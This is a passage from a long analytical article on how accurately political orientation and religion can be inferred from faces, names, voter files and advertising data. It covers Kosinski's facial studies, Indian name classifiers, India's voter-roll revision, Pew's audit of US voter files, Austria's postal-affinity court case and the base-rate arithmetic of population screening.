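| 5 | 549 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 375 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 207 | 0.17 |
| 11 | 145 | 0.21 |
| 12 | 94 | 0.16 |
| 13 | 59 | 0.02 |
| 15 | 16 | 0.00 |

The 0.21 is the highest value in the series, and it comes from only 145 faces, a quarter of the total. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.36. Kosinski and colleagues say that the results fall after 11 ratings because so few faces were left, which made the results unstable. But the peak also comes from a small sample, and the highest of 15 unstable numbers will usually be too high.

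Averaging helps because the raters' mistakes partly cancel out. If those mistakes are completely unrelated, averaging 11 raters' judgments multiplies the correlation by at most √11, or about 3.3, which would raise the measured single-rater correlation of 0.02 to about 0.07. For 11 raters to reach 0.21, a single rater would need a correlation of at least 0.06. The data don't rule that out, but it is three times the measured value.

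Many raters also seem to have been guessing or not paying attention. They were asked whether each person tended to vote for liberals and whether that person tended to vote for conservatives, and their two answers were almost unrelated when they should have been opposites. A single rater could tell almost nothing about a student's politics from one of these photographs.

### Large jaws or tilted heads

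The size of the lower face was the only facial measurement that clearly correlated with political orientation. Kosinski and colleagues calculated it for the 436 white students by dividing the height of the lower face by the distance between the pupils. Liberals tended to have smaller lower faces (a correlation of −0.14 after controlling for age and gender). Skin colour, eye colour, body mass index and the software's estimates of emotional expression did not predict political orientation better than chance.

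Andrews and colleagues argue that head tilt is a simpler explanation. If someone tips their head slightly forward, the chin looks smaller and the nose and lips appear lower in the picture. They argue that the average liberal face looks like this, while the average conservative face, with its wider jaw and more visible nostrils, looks tipped back. The students were told to hold their chins at a right angle to their bodies, but Andrews and colleagues doubt that the average 19-year-old can do this precisely. They recommend a bite bar, which people hold between their teeth to keep their heads still.

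Kosinski and colleagues accept that head orientation may have played some role, but think it was small. They averaged the numbers for each face with those for its mirror image. This does not help much here, because mirroring cancels a turn to the left or right but not a forward tilt. They also point out that head orientation was only weakly related to politics even in the uncontrolled pictures of 2021, with a correlation of about 0.10. This argument is better, though 0.10 is not much smaller than the 0.14 for the lower face.

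The tilt explanation is plausible but unproven, because Andrews and colleagues inferred it from average faces and heat maps without measuring the angle of the head in each picture. Three-dimensional scans of the students' heads would settle the question. If tilt explained the whole result, the link with politics would still be real, but it would be with how people hold their heads.

### From students to legislators

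Kosinski and colleagues next tested a model trained only on the white students, using official portraits of 3,401 American, British and Canadian legislators. The correlation between its predictions and the legislators' party was 0.13 overall, 0.08 in Britain, and 0.15 in both the United States and Canada. In an evenly split group, a model with a correlation of 0.13 would classify about 55 people in 100 correctly.

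It is surprising that the model worked on the politicians at all, because most were much older than the students and most were smiling. It also worked for men and women separately, so it was not just detecting gender. The results for politicians are the paper's strongest evidence that the pattern is not limited to one university.

Politicians are a poor test of whether ordinary voters' faces differ by political orientation, because parties and voters choose politicians partly for their looks. The abstract of Aarhus University's *Facial Finetuning* (2025), a study of several thousand Danish politicians, reports that those with more attractive and trustworthy faces got better places on the ballot and more votes. For conservative politicians, looking dominant was also linked to success or failure. According to IZA World of Labor, an economics reference site, observers have rated right-wing politicians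 as better looking in Europe, the United States and Australia, and voters treat good looks as a sign of conservatism. LSE's *Right wing politicians look more alike than those on the left* (2021) describes an analysis of official portraits in which Republicans looked more like one another than Democrats did, and British Conservatives more like one another than Labour members did, even when only white men were compared.

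Selection of this kind could make politicians' faces differ by party even if voters' faces did not. It cannot fully explain the 0.13, because the model learned from students, who had not been elected. Head tilt could explain both the party difference and the 0.13 if conservatives among students and politicians alike tend to hold their chins higher.

### How a face and a vote might be connected

Kosinski and colleagues argue that it would be extraordinary if faces and politics were completely unrelated, because there are so many ways in which they could be connected. They sort these into three kinds:

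- A face may influence its owner's politics. People with large jaws may become more dominant because others treat them that way, or good-looking people may earn more and move to the right as they get richer.
- Something else may influence both, such as genes, hormones, poverty or exposure to alcohol before birth.
- Politics, or the personality behind it, may change the face. Liberals smile more intensely, which could leave different wrinkles, and conservatives may drink and smoke less.

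The study did not test any of these. Twin studies suggest that genes account for more than half of the variation in both facial features and political orientation, but the genes may be different ones. Height and blood group, for example, are both highly heritable, but knowing one barely helps predict the other.

Indirect links also tend to produce weak correlations. If a facial feature and political orientation are related only because both depend on a third factor, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with that factor, so two correlations of 0.3 give only 0.09. Producing a correlation of 0.22 would take several such links, all in the same direction. Wrinkles can explain little in a group of 22-year-olds, and Kosinski and colleagues more or less acknowledge this when they say that some of these processes had had little time to take effect.

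The argument makes a correlation slightly above zero believable, but it doesn't show that stable facial features produced the correlation in the study. Andrews and colleagues go further and say that only direct evidence of a mechanism could support a claim about biological causes.

In notes published with the 2021 study, Kosinski had already suggested several of these causes, including testosterone. He called physiognomy, the old practice of judging character from faces, unscientific and racist, but added that some of its claims may have been right by accident. Os Keyes, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told VentureBeat that such studies were junk science, partly because they relied on research that traces people's traits to too much or too little testosterone in the womb.

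### Later tests

In an interview for the news article *Artificial intelligence can predict political beliefs from expressionless faces* (Dolan, 2024), Kosinski said the results with students should be treated as tentative until independent researchers had replicated them. No other team appears to have replicated them with photographs taken under similar conditions. The main studies all come from North America and western Europe, so there is little basis for applying their figures to countries where politics does not divide neatly into left and right.

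*I Replicated a Famous Political Psychology Experiment*, a 2026 blog post by elmerdata.ai, describes a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general-purpose AI model from Anthropic. The blogger gave the model black-and-white pictures of the faces of 50 Republican members of Congress and 50 members of the Democratic caucus, and it classified 76 of the 100 correctly. In the 2010 experiment that the blogger set out to replicate, people classified Senate candidates correctly about 57% of the time.

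The model correctly identified 46 of the 50 Republicans but only 30 of the 50 Democrats. Labelling every white man a Republican would produce a similar pattern, because most Republicans in Congress are white men and so are many Democrats. The blogger did not match the politicians by age, gender or ethnicity. The model may also have recognised some of them, since portraits of members of Congress are widely available online. Either problem would make the 76% accuracy a poor guide to how well the model would do with strangers.

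### Does the explanation matter for privacy?

Kosinski answers much of this criticism by arguing that what the predictions are based on hardly matters for privacy, because few people could keep up a disguise. If people did, he expects programs would soon learn to use other cues.

This is a reasonable answer for people who have already put photographs of themselves online, because a program can still infer their politics even if it relies on cues such as sunglasses and camera angle. Kosinski told Dolan that much of the information in profile pictures probably comes from choices made by the person in the photo, so he and his critics largely agree on that point.

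But the explanation does affect which photographs are dangerous. People choose their profile pictures, often from dozens, but not their passport photographs or the frames a security camera records. If the information lies mostly in those choices, much of it will be missing from the pictures that Kosinski emphasises in his warning, those that governments can collect without anyone's cooperation. Kosinski and colleagues accepted in 2024 that this matters, arguing that surveillance is more threatening than people thought because stable features, which are hard to change, carry a substantial part of the information.

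The researchers' own figures suggest that this part is small. A program trained on dating profiles will probably have an AUC below 0.72 on identity-card photographs. The two studies don't show how far below, because the researchers tested only the other direction, training on controlled photographs and testing on politicians' portraits.

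## Religion from personal names

A name can be strong evidence of a person's religion, but only in some countries. In India, a program given only a person's name and that of a parent or spouse found 96% of the Muslims in a national survey, and 94% of the people it classified as Muslim were Muslim. The same method would be nearly useless in a country where Catholics, Protestants and atheists give their children the same names.

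### Why names differ by faith

Names distinguish two religions best when their followers take names from different languages and seldom borrow from each other. *It's All in the Name* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2023) describes this pattern in India, where Muslim names come from Arabic, Persian and Turkish, and most other names come from Sanskrit or the Dravidian languages. Sanskrit lacks the sounds written F, Q and Z, and Classical Arabic lacks P, so a name containing a Q is probably Muslim and one containing a P probably isn't. Islamic guidance in South Asia makes the names more distinct by recommending names from the Quran and discouraging names that resemble Hindu ones.

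Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, tested Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash on 3,500 Lebanese voters, 500 from each of the seven largest sects. The voter file records each person's sect. The model identified the correct sect for 66.5% of them, compared with 14% for random guessing. It was right for 97% of Armenian Orthodox voters, whose names are distinctive, but only 34% of Greek Catholics, whose names overlap with those of other sects.

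An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026), reported 12% for "Roman Catholics", who appear to be the same group under a different translation. If so, the wording of the categories may have caused some of the model's errors. The earlier version also shows that names can sometimes distinguish branches of one religion. Gemini correctly identified 86% of Shia voters, who often have names such as Hussein and Ali, and 77% of Sunni voters.

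Where names don't differ by faith, a program needs other evidence, such as people's posts or the Facebook likes that Kosinski and colleagues used to tell Christians from Muslims. A program that looks for words such as "praying" and "church" will miss people who don't write about their religion. Names don't indicate how devout people are, but nearly everyone's name appears in some official record.

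### From name lists to letter patterns

Raphael Susewind's Name2community (2015) looks up each part of a name in a list of names sorted by religion. As Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi explain in their appendix, it counts matches twice, once by spelling and once by pronunciation, so that variant spellings still match. Suppose a surname has S matches by spelling, of which Sₘ are Muslim, and P by pronunciation, of which Pₘ are Muslim. Its certainty index for "Muslim" is

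1 − (S − Sₘ)/S × (P − Pₘ)/P.

If three of four spelling matches and six of ten pronunciation matches are Muslim, the index is 1 − 0.25 × 0.4, or 0.9. The program lowers this figure if the list contains many ambiguous names, combines the indices for all parts of the name, and picks the religion with the highest result.

A list only works for the names on it. When Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi tried Name2community on a single name per person, it could classify only 65% of people, so they trained programs on sequences of letters instead. Their data came from a 2006 survey of more than 115,000 rural households in 17 Indian states, in which people gave their religion, their own name and that of a parent or spouse. About 9% of the respondents were Muslim.

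The researchers' preferred program, a support vector machine, gives a weight to each sequence of letters in a name, such as "fa", "far" and "ooq" in "Farooq", and adds up the weights, much as logistic regression does. In a related model that they examined in detail, "uddin" (from the Arabic for "of the faith") made a name more likely to be classified as Muslim, and "dev" (Sanskrit for "god") made it less likely. These programs can classify names that were not in their training data because most such names contain some sequences that were.

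The test covered 11,543 people whose names were not used in training, 1,051 of them Muslim. Given only a person's own name, the program identified 94% of the Muslims, and 90% of the people it labeled Muslim were Muslim. With a relative's name added, it identified 1,011 of the 1,051 (96%) and wrongly labeled about 63 other people as Muslim.

The second test covered 20,000 household heads in rural Uttar Pradesh. With two names, precision and recall were both about 94%. With one name, precision fell to 83% and recall to 88%, mainly because nearly 60% of the records gave only a first name. Two annotators inferred the religion labels in this test from the names. They seem to have been reliable, since their labels matched the stated religion for 99.2% of 1,000 people from the survey.

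### Sikhs, Christians and Jains

The researchers also trained a version that chooses among six religions. These are its results with two names per person:

| Religion | People tested | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindu | 14,540 | 98% | 99% |
| Muslim | 1,570 | 97% | 96% |
| Sikh | 551 | 84% | 86% |
| Christian | 421 | 89% | 69% |
| Buddhist | 73 | 93% | 71% |
| Jain | 52 | 78% | 48% |

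In most of its errors, the program labelled members of religious minorities as Hindus. It misclassified 320 Muslims, Sikhs, Christians, Buddhists and Jains, and labelled 297 of them Hindu. Sikh, Jain and Buddhist names have the same linguistic roots as Hindu ones, and Indians who convert to Christianity often keep their original names. The program also labelled 89 Hindus as Sikhs, probably in part because the surname Singh is common in both communities. The figure for Jains is rough because the test included so few of them.

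This program would therefore produce a fairly complete list of Indian Muslims, but its list of Christians would omit three in ten.

Language models can also infer religion from names without training data for the task. In the earlier version of Dasanaike's study, Gemini classified a sample of Indian voters as 13.9% Muslim and 2.1% Christian, compared with 14.2% and 2.3% in the census. The sample had at most 1,000 voters, and the Muslim share of a random sample that size typically differs from the true share by about one percentage point, so the close match was partly luck. As with the election forecasts made from X accounts, a correct total doesn't show that the individual guesses were right.

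### A family's community, not a person's belief

The survey labels record which religion people said they belonged to. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi cite a Pew survey of 29,999 adults in India in which 98% still had the religion they were raised in. Names predict the labels so well because parents choose a name that fits their religious community, and the child usually stays in that community.

None of this measures belief or practice. If one of two brothers prays five times a day and the other is an atheist, the program will probably label both Muslim. It cannot label anyone non-religious, because its six categories cover everybody in the survey.

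A model that infers religion from names will usually assign converts who keep their old names to their old religion. In India, 2% of people have left the religion they were raised in, and 2% of the country's 960 million registered voters is about 19 million people.

Mixed families cause a different problem. The researchers assumed that relatives share a religion, so in training they gave the parent's or spouse's name the same label as the respondent's. The program may classify a Hindu woman as Muslim because of her Muslim husband's name, and the name of a child from such a marriage may reflect only one parent's community. These cases hardly affect the average, since surveys find that only 1% to 2% of Indian marriages are mixed. With both names, the program correctly identified 96% of Muslim women, the same share as for all Muslims.

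A name is a proxy for religion, as ethnicity is in China's screening of Uyghurs. This imprecision may matter little for studying discrimination, because a landlord who refuses to rent to Muslims will probably also turn away an atheist with a Muslim name.

### Measuring discrimination

India's census records religion but publishes only totals, for areas no smaller than a sub-district. Land records and lists of welfare recipients include names but not religion. Researchers can use a classifier to infer religion from these names and check whether Muslims get less than their share.

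Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi applied their classifier to elections from 1962 to 2021. In national elections, Muslims' share of candidates rose in line with their share of the population, but their share of winners steadily declined. *Political Power-Sharing, Firm Entry, and Economic Growth* (2026) used a classifier to identify Hindu politicians and company directors before inferring their caste, and passed doubtful names to three language models. Its precision was 96.3% and its recall 98.2%. These figures are less impressive than they look because about 80% of Indians are Hindu, so a program that called everyone Hindu would have a precision of about 80% and a recall of 100%.

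Classification errors tend to hide discrimination. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, derive the size of the effect for racial gaps, and the same algebra works for religion. Let a be the share of people labelled Muslim who are not, and b the share of people labelled non-Muslim who are. If the outcome doesn't depend on a person's name once religion and location are known, then

measured gap = true gap × (1 − a − b).

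When the Muslim classifier uses two names, a is about 0.059 and b is about 0.004, so a true gap of 10 percentage points would appear as 9.4. The formula fails if misclassified people differ from others of their religion. For example, if Christians with Hindu names are poorer than other Christians, Christians will look richer than they are. Chasalow and colleagues recommend using each person's probabilities instead of a single label.

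### Finding people to harm

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi considered whether their program could help someone target a minority, and concluded that it would add little danger because Indians can already recognise religion from names. A landlord can do this with an applicant's name, and rioters can do it with a public list. The government also has the census.

This argument is convincing for one flat or one street, but not for a whole country. The researchers report that their programs classify 50,000 to 500,000 names a second. At that rate, classifying all 960 million voters would take between half an hour and five and a half hours. A party worker or local official, who has no access to individual census answers, would then have a nearly complete list of Muslim voters.

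### The revision of India's voter rolls

India's largest current dispute about names and religion concerns software that, as far as is known, does not classify anyone by religion. In June 2025 the Election Commission began a Special Intensive Revision of the voter rolls to remove dead, duplicate and ineligible voters. Geo News' *Indians struggle to prove voting eligibility amid voter roll revision* (2026) reports that voters must link themselves, a parent or a grandparent to the 2002–03 rolls.

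The Reporters' Collective's *ECI misled the SC on SIR in West Bengal* reports that the Election Commission of India failed to link 3% of voters in West Bengal, fewer than it had expected. The Commission then used the same matching software to search for "logical discrepancies", such as a mismatch in a parent's name or an unusual age difference between parent and child. *ECI's software branded 3.66 crore voters as suspects*, also from The Reporters' Collective, reports that the software at first flagged 13.1 million voters in West Bengal (17%) and 23.5 million in Madhya Pradesh (nearly 40%).

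Muslims were heavily over-represented in several of the resulting lists. The first two rows below come from The Straits Times' *Why India’s voter revision drive has stoked fear and anger* (2026), which cites the newspaper *The Hindu* for Delhi and the Sabar Institute, a research group, for West Bengal. The third comes from Rediff's *Muslim names in LD lists exceed population share in 4 Kolkata seats* (2026) and the last from Alt News' *Four more Bengal constituencies, same pattern*.

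| Area | Muslim share of voters | Muslim share of flagged voters |
|---|---|---|
| Delhi | 13.6% | about 20% |
| West Bengal | about 27% | about 70% |
| Kolkata Port | about 50% | 82% |
| Six West Bengal constituencies | 51.7% | 92.6% |

The West Bengal figures refer to voters whose cases officials had placed under adjudication. In the six constituencies, they included 42% of Muslim voters and 3.5% of Hindu voters.

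The Commission does not publish voters' religion, so its critics had to infer it. For the Kolkata figures, the Sabar Institute used a machine learning model that sorts names into Muslim and non-Muslim. The institute described the model's accuracy only as "reasonably high", but ordinary errors could not produce gaps this large. With the error rates from Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's survey test, a group that was 27% Muslim would appear to be about 26% Muslim. Misspelled names might be both harder to classify and more likely to be flagged, but the model would have to misclassify a very large number of them to turn 27% into 70%.

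In parts of West Bengal, the checks fell mostly on Muslims, but these numbers do not show that anyone intended this. A program that compares spellings could have this effect without any information about religion, for instance if clerks spell Muslim names less consistently. In Madhya Pradesh, where Muslims are a small minority, most of the flagged voters must have been non-Muslims.

Other lists show a less consistent pattern. *Hyderabad SIR flags 19.4 lakh voters for deletion* (Bishnu J, 2026) reports that 40.7% of the 1.94 million entries marked for deletion in Hyderabad had Muslim names. But Muslims made up about 43% of the district's population in the 2011 census, so this is not evidence that they were over-represented. In Delhi, about a third of voters were missing from the draft roll, and The Wire's *Delhi SIR* found that those missing were mostly working-age men in temporary or informal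 housing, many of them migrant workers.

The Commission says the revision is lawful and needed to keep foreign nationals off the rolls. It has ordered an independent technical audit of its systems. Mathrubhumi's *Delhi draft electoral roll* reports about 2.7 million disputed deletions in West Bengal and some 700,000 appeals. The Supreme Court has said removal from a roll does not make anyone a non-citizen. But according to The Straits Times, officials in West Bengal have orders to deny welfare benefits to people removed from the rolls, and Indian media have reported that police or border forces detained some of them and pushed some into Bangladesh.

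## Party labels assigned to whole electorates

Anyone who wants a list of Indian voters by religion has to infer religion from names, but in much of the United States the official voter list states each person's party, and campaigns can obtain it. Companies use statistical models to infer the party of everyone else, and often their religion. Facebook and Austria's postal service have also given political labels to huge numbers of people. Most of the experiments described so far left out people whose affiliation the researchers did not know, whereas these organisations worked with whoever was in their records. The people they labelled seldom had a chance to correct mistakes.

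### How companies build a voter file

After the disputed presidential election of 2000, Congress required each state to keep a single computerised list of its registered voters. This made it much easier for companies to assemble a national database, or voter file. According to *Commercial Voter Files and the Study of U.S. Politics* (Igielnik, Keeter and colleagues, 2018), the companies compare the combined lists with the records that credit bureaus and other businesses keep on nearly all adults, and add people who aren't registered. Then they attach consumer data such as mortgage amounts, magazine subscriptions and hunting licences. Political consultants also add census data about each voter's neighbourhood, according to the law review article *Elite Political Ignorance* (Elmendorf and Wood, 2018).

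The ballot is secret, so official records show whether someone voted but not for whom. The political scientist Eitan Hersh explains in *The Perceived Partisan* (2015) that two kinds of public record reveal party. Some states let voters register as members of a party, and some record which party's ballot a voter took in a primary election. In 2010, seventeen states had both kinds of record.

Companies predict voters' party affiliation when no record of it is available. TargetSmart's *Understanding modeled data* explains that the company trains a model on survey answers and marks the resulting party labels as "Modeled", and it warns that they may be inaccurate. The California Republican Party's *Modeled Scores* describes a similar system run by the Republican National Committee, which gives every registered voter in California a score from 0 to 1 for traits such as supporting the Republican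 Party.

A model that scores a whole electorate may be trained on only a few thousand people. Murmuration, an organisation that supplies voter data, surveyed 8,002 registered voters online in December 2025 and trained a model to predict their answers from age, race, gender, location, voting history and commercial data. The model predicts support for laws that make voting easier, but models that predict party are built in much the same way. Because Murmuration has those facts for all registered voters in the country, it can score people it has never surveyed.

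In 2017, Republican consultants revealed the scale of these systems when they left a national file on an unsecured server. The file contained the estimated probability that each of 198 million voters supported each of 46 policies, candidates and beliefs. A reporter who looked himself up called the predictions "astonishingly accurate", but Elmendorf and Wood point out that this is one anecdote.

### Pew's test of five files

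In a study for Pew Research Center, Igielnik and colleagues tested the files of five companies. Two were nonpartisan, two worked mainly for Democrats and one worked mainly for Republicans. The researchers gave each company the names, addresses and other details of members of Pew's survey panel, which is designed to represent all American adults. Each company looked for the members in its file and returned the information it had on them. The researchers compared this information with what 3,985 members had said about themselves in surveys.

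Nobody had to post about politics or state a party in public to be in this test, so it comes closer to testing the general public than most of the experiments with likes, posts and photographs. But the panel members had agreed to take regular surveys and were more politically engaged than average. The companies would probably have found a smaller share of a truly random group.

The companies still missed many people, finding between 50% and 79% of the panel, and 69% on average. Only 42% of members were in all five files, and 9% were in none. These rates differed partly because some companies were more cautious about making matches. Pew Research Center judged 99% of the matches likely to be accurate for the company that found only half of the panel, compared with 94% to 97% for the others.

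The people hardest to find were those who were young, Hispanic or unregistered, or who had recently moved. All five companies found 59% of people aged 65 and over, but only 22% of those under 30 and 14% of those who had moved in the past year. The abstract of another study, quoted in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Study finds at least 23% of the US population isn't included*, reports that at least 11% of adult citizens are on no voter or marketing list and another 12% are listed at an address where they don't live.

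On average, the companies' party predictions matched the survey answers for 67% of the people they found, ranging from 59% for the worst file to 76% for the best. The best file included 79% of the panel, so a client who bought it would have had the right party for about 60% of the panel (0.79 × 0.76), the wrong party for about 19%, and no record for 21%.

The companies' average accuracy of 67% is no better than what Kim and Zilinsky got from age, race, religion and similar facts alone. The comparison is a little unfair to the companies, because Kim and Zilinsky's model only had to choose between two parties, while the companies could also label someone an independent. One company did so for 20% of the people it found, although only 3% of the panel members said they leaned towards neither party.

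All the files were better at identifying Democrats than Republicans. The best one correctly labelled 85% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans. Igielnik and colleagues attribute part of this gap to race, since a large majority of black Americans are Democrats or lean Democratic. A model that relies on this pattern will label most black voters correctly but usually mislabel black Republicans.

These results are from 2016, and the companies have revised their models since then. No one appears to have published a comparable test of party or religion labels in 2025 or 2026. The closest is a 2025 US Census Bureau technical note by Mira, *Evaluating the Quality of a National Voter Registration File Using Administrative Records*, which checked a company's 2020 file for duplicate registrations and assessed the quality of its addresses and demographic data, but did not check party.

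### How much comes from public registration

In *Hacking the Electorate* (2015), Hersh examined campaign databases and surveyed thousands of the workers who use them. He concluded that most of what campaigns know about individual voters comes from public records, and that commercial data add comparatively little.

His clearest evidence, which Elmendorf and Wood summarise, is the pattern of scores that the leading Democratic data company gave voters to estimate the probability that each was a Democrat. Most scores were close to 0 or 1 in states with party registration, but they were spread fairly evenly from 0 to 1 in states without it. Surveys suggested that the mix of Democrats and Republicans was similar in both groups of states, so the company knew less about voters in the states without registration.

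Even if the scores are reliable, so that 70% of voters with a score of 0.7 are Democrats, the accuracy of party labels depends on how the scores are distributed. Assigning the likelier party to a voter with score p is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the labels are right 75% of the time on average. If half the voters have a score of 0.05 and the other half 0.95, the labels are right 95% of the time.

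But the voters behind the higher figure had already told the state which party they belong to, so the companies hardly had to infer it. Pew's 67% seems to average over both kinds of state, so the companies were probably less accurate than that for people who had never stated a party.

Elmendorf and Wood also describe a study by Kyle Endres with similar findings. Endres located about 4,000 survey respondents in the Republican National Committee's file and compared the file's predictions of their policy views with their own answers.

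| State | Public record includes | Predictions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | Race and party | 68% to 82% |
| Colorado | Party | 43% to 72% |
| Virginia | Neither | 45% to 60% |

Three states are too few to prove that the records caused the difference, and policy views are harder to predict than party. Still, the predictions for Virginia were little better than a coin toss, even though the Republicans had consumer data there too.

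Some political databases have 3,000 to 4,000 fields per person, The Intercept (2015) reported, but a modeller named Bonier told the site that age, gender, ethnicity and party registration, which he called "very simple and benign", were the most predictive. Knowing whether someone owned a cat or a dog generally didn't help.

In California, Florida and South Dakota, 29% of active registered voters belong to neither major party, according to voter-file figures in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). Many of them probably lean towards one, but the public record does not show which. Campaigns also want to find undecided voters, but Hersh found that for most types of swing voter, a campaign would misidentify more than half of the people it picked out.

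Some researchers avoid modelled labels for this reason. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) matched LinkedIn users to the file from L2, a large voter-data company, but used party affiliation only for people in the 33 states where L2 has registration records.

Some people have treated a modelled party label as if the voter had chosen it. In 2022 the Associated Press reported that more than a million voters had switched to the Republicans. The data company Catalist disputed this in *Voter Registration and Party Switching (2020 - 2022)*, which found that registered Democrats and Republicans had left their parties at the same rate. In *Party Switcher Data Doesn’t Lie, but It’s Easy to Misinterpret*, apparently about the same report, the Messina Group objected that the reporters had counted modelled changes of party as real ones. A modelled label can change when a company revises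 its model or a voter moves to a different neighbourhood, even if the voter's politics have not changed.

### Religion in the files

The companies did much worse with religion. Igielnik and colleagues looked at panel members who said they belonged to a religion. The table shows how often the files were right about these people when they listed a religion for them at all:

| Religion | Panel members | Correctly labelled, lowest to highest file |
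|---|---|---|
| Protestant | 1,790 | 62% to 77% |
| Catholic | 726 | 46% to 51% |
| Jewish | 139 | 21% to 60% |
| Mormon | 81 | 15% to 45% |
| Buddhist | 29 | 3% to 22% |
| Muslim | 27 | 33% to 55% |
| Hindu | 26 | 3% to 46% |

If blanks count as errors, the files had the right religion for between 39% and 61% of the religious members they found. That is no better than labelling everyone a Protestant, which would have been right for about 60% of them (before Pew weighted the panel to reflect the population). Two of the companies left many people's religion blank and were right for only about 64% of the people they did label.

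The labels have some value. One company was right about 60% of the Jewish panel members for whom it listed a religion, though fewer than one in twenty of the religious members were Jewish. But it had no religion for 39% of the religious members it found, so it probably identified well under 60% of the Jewish ones. A buyer would also need to know what share of the people labelled Jewish were in fact Jewish. The figures for Muslims, Hindus and Buddhists come from fewer than 30 people each and could easily be off by 15 percentage points or more.

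Nearly a quarter of American adults have no religion, and the files had no category for them. Some people were "unclassified", but in the two files for which the researchers give a figure, only 28% and 36% of the unclassified people were non-religious. Most atheists in these files are therefore listed with a religion. The program that infers religion from Indian names also has no category for non-religious people, but this matters less because few Indians call themselves non-religious.

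### Facebook's advertising labels

Hersh reports that congressional offices have adopted campaigns' voter files for handling constituents' requests, so staff may see a guess about the politics of the person asking for help. Few voters ever see these guesses about themselves. Elmendorf and Wood worry that as the guesses improve, legislators will do less for people who appear to support the other side.

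Facebook's "ad preferences" page let users see how Facebook had labelled them. In September 2018, Pew Research Center directed American adults with Facebook accounts to this page and asked what they found, for its report *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (2019). Facebook had given 51% of the 963 participants a political label, according to Marketing Charts' *Facebook Users Uncomfortable With Interest Categorization*. Of those with a label, 73% called it accurate, 18% not very accurate and 9% not accurate at all. About 14% of all participants therefore had a label they considered inaccurate.

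The 73% covers both stated and inferred politics, because Facebook inferred a label from users' likes only if they had not stated their politics in their profile. Inference must have produced some of the 51%, and probably a larger share of the errors. The test was also fairly easy to pass, since users saw the label before judging it and could call it "somewhat" accurate. Many people with mixed views might accept "moderate" but describe themselves differently if asked before seeing the label. On the other hand, some users may have rejected a label because they disliked the word.

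Advertisers relied on these labels. In 2016 the Trump campaign paid for ads that Facebook showed only to users it classified as moderate. In Pew's survey, 74% of people had not known that Facebook kept a list of their interests and traits. Lee Rainie, Pew's director of internet research, thought this showed how little Americans understood about what happens to their data (Fortune, 2019). Users cannot object to labels they don't know about, so Facebook could not rely on complaints to find the wrong ones.

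### Austrian Post

In Austria, one man found out that he had been assigned a party affinity and went to court. From 2017, Österreichische Post, the country's postal company, used an algorithm to estimate how close each of millions of Austrians was to the various parties. It had their names, addresses and birth dates. According to the privacy group noyb's *Legal Analysis* of the case, the company aimed to sell the results for election advertising.

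The man, a lawyer, asked the company what data it had on him and learned that he supposedly had a "high affinity" for the far-right Freedom Party (FPÖ). He had not consented to this. According to the law firm Arthur Cox (2022), he called the label insulting, shameful and extremely damaging to his reputation, and demanded 1,000 euros for his upset, loss of confidence and feeling of exposure. The company had not shared the label with anyone.

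According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-300/21* (2023), the algorithm sorted addresses into target groups by social and demographic criteria. Such a method gives everyone in a group the same label. In an invented example, the party gets 25% of the vote nationally but 40% among men of a certain age in a certain district. "High affinity" fairly describes that group, but at least 60% of the men in it don't vote for the party. The company could defend the label as statistically sound, but a man who detested the party could reasonably call it false. The company does not seem to have published any test of how often its labels were right.

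The first two Austrian courts refused him compensation. The Supreme Court then ruled that the company had acted unlawfully. According to CMS, another law firm, the court reasoned that a calculated party affinity attributes a political opinion to a person and is therefore specially protected data under EU law, so the company needed his explicit consent. By that reasoning, the label would have been unlawful even if it had been correct.

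The Supreme Court was less sure about compensation and asked the EU Court of Justice for guidance. On 4 May 2023, that court held that a breach of data protection law entitles a person to compensation only if it caused them damage. The damage can be emotional and does not have to reach any minimum level of seriousness. National courts decide the amount of compensation.

Some lawyers found this unhelpful. A commentator in EU Law Live defended the judgment's overall approach but agreed that the judges could have explained much more clearly what counts as non-material damage. The Court of Justice left the Austrian courts to decide whether being taken for a Freedom Party supporter warranted 1,000 euros in compensation.

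## How errors multiply when a whole population is screened

Austrian Post and the American data companies were guessing at party support, which many people have. A state looking for members of a small movement has a harder task, because non-members outnumber members so heavily that even with a low error rate, most of the people it flags can be non-members. The AUC alone doesn't show what share of the flagged people are non-members.

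### One screening, step by step

Suppose a state screens 10 million people for a movement to which 1% of them belong, so 100,000 are members and 9.9 million are not. If officials accept a false alarm rate of 5% and set the cut-off accordingly, the program will flag 495,000 non-members, whatever its AUC.

The AUC determines how many members it finds. If the scores of members and non-members form two bell curves of equal width, the calculation for an AUC of 0.72 goes like this:

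1. The distance between the two averages is d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.72), or 0.82 standard deviations. (Φ⁻¹ is Φ in reverse. Here it gives the point on a standard bell curve with 72% of the area below it.)
2. On any bell curve, 5% of the area lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average. The cut-off is therefore 1.645 above the non-members' average.
3. The members' average is 0.82 higher, so the cut-off is only about 0.82 above theirs. Recall is Φ(−0.82), or 20.6%.
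4. The program finds 20,600 members and flags 515,600 people in all, so its precision is 4%.

With an AUC of 0.91, d is 1.90 and recall is 59.9%. The program finds 59,900 members, with a precision of 11%. These two AUCs come from Kosinski's study of political orientation and Wang and Kosinski's result for identifying gay men from five pictures each. Neither study looked for members of a movement, so the figures are only examples of a weak and a strong classifier.

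The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of lie detectors used by American security agencies, relies on the same bell-curve model. It cautions against taking the exact results literally, but says their rough size should hold for any realistic test.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, uses a shortcut that gives the same precision. The shortcut multiplies the odds of membership before screening by the likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false alarm rate, to get the odds that a flag is correct. In the example, the odds before screening are 1 to 99 and a flag is 4.1 times as likely for a member as for a non-member, so the odds that a flag is correct are 4.1 to 99, a precision of about 4%.

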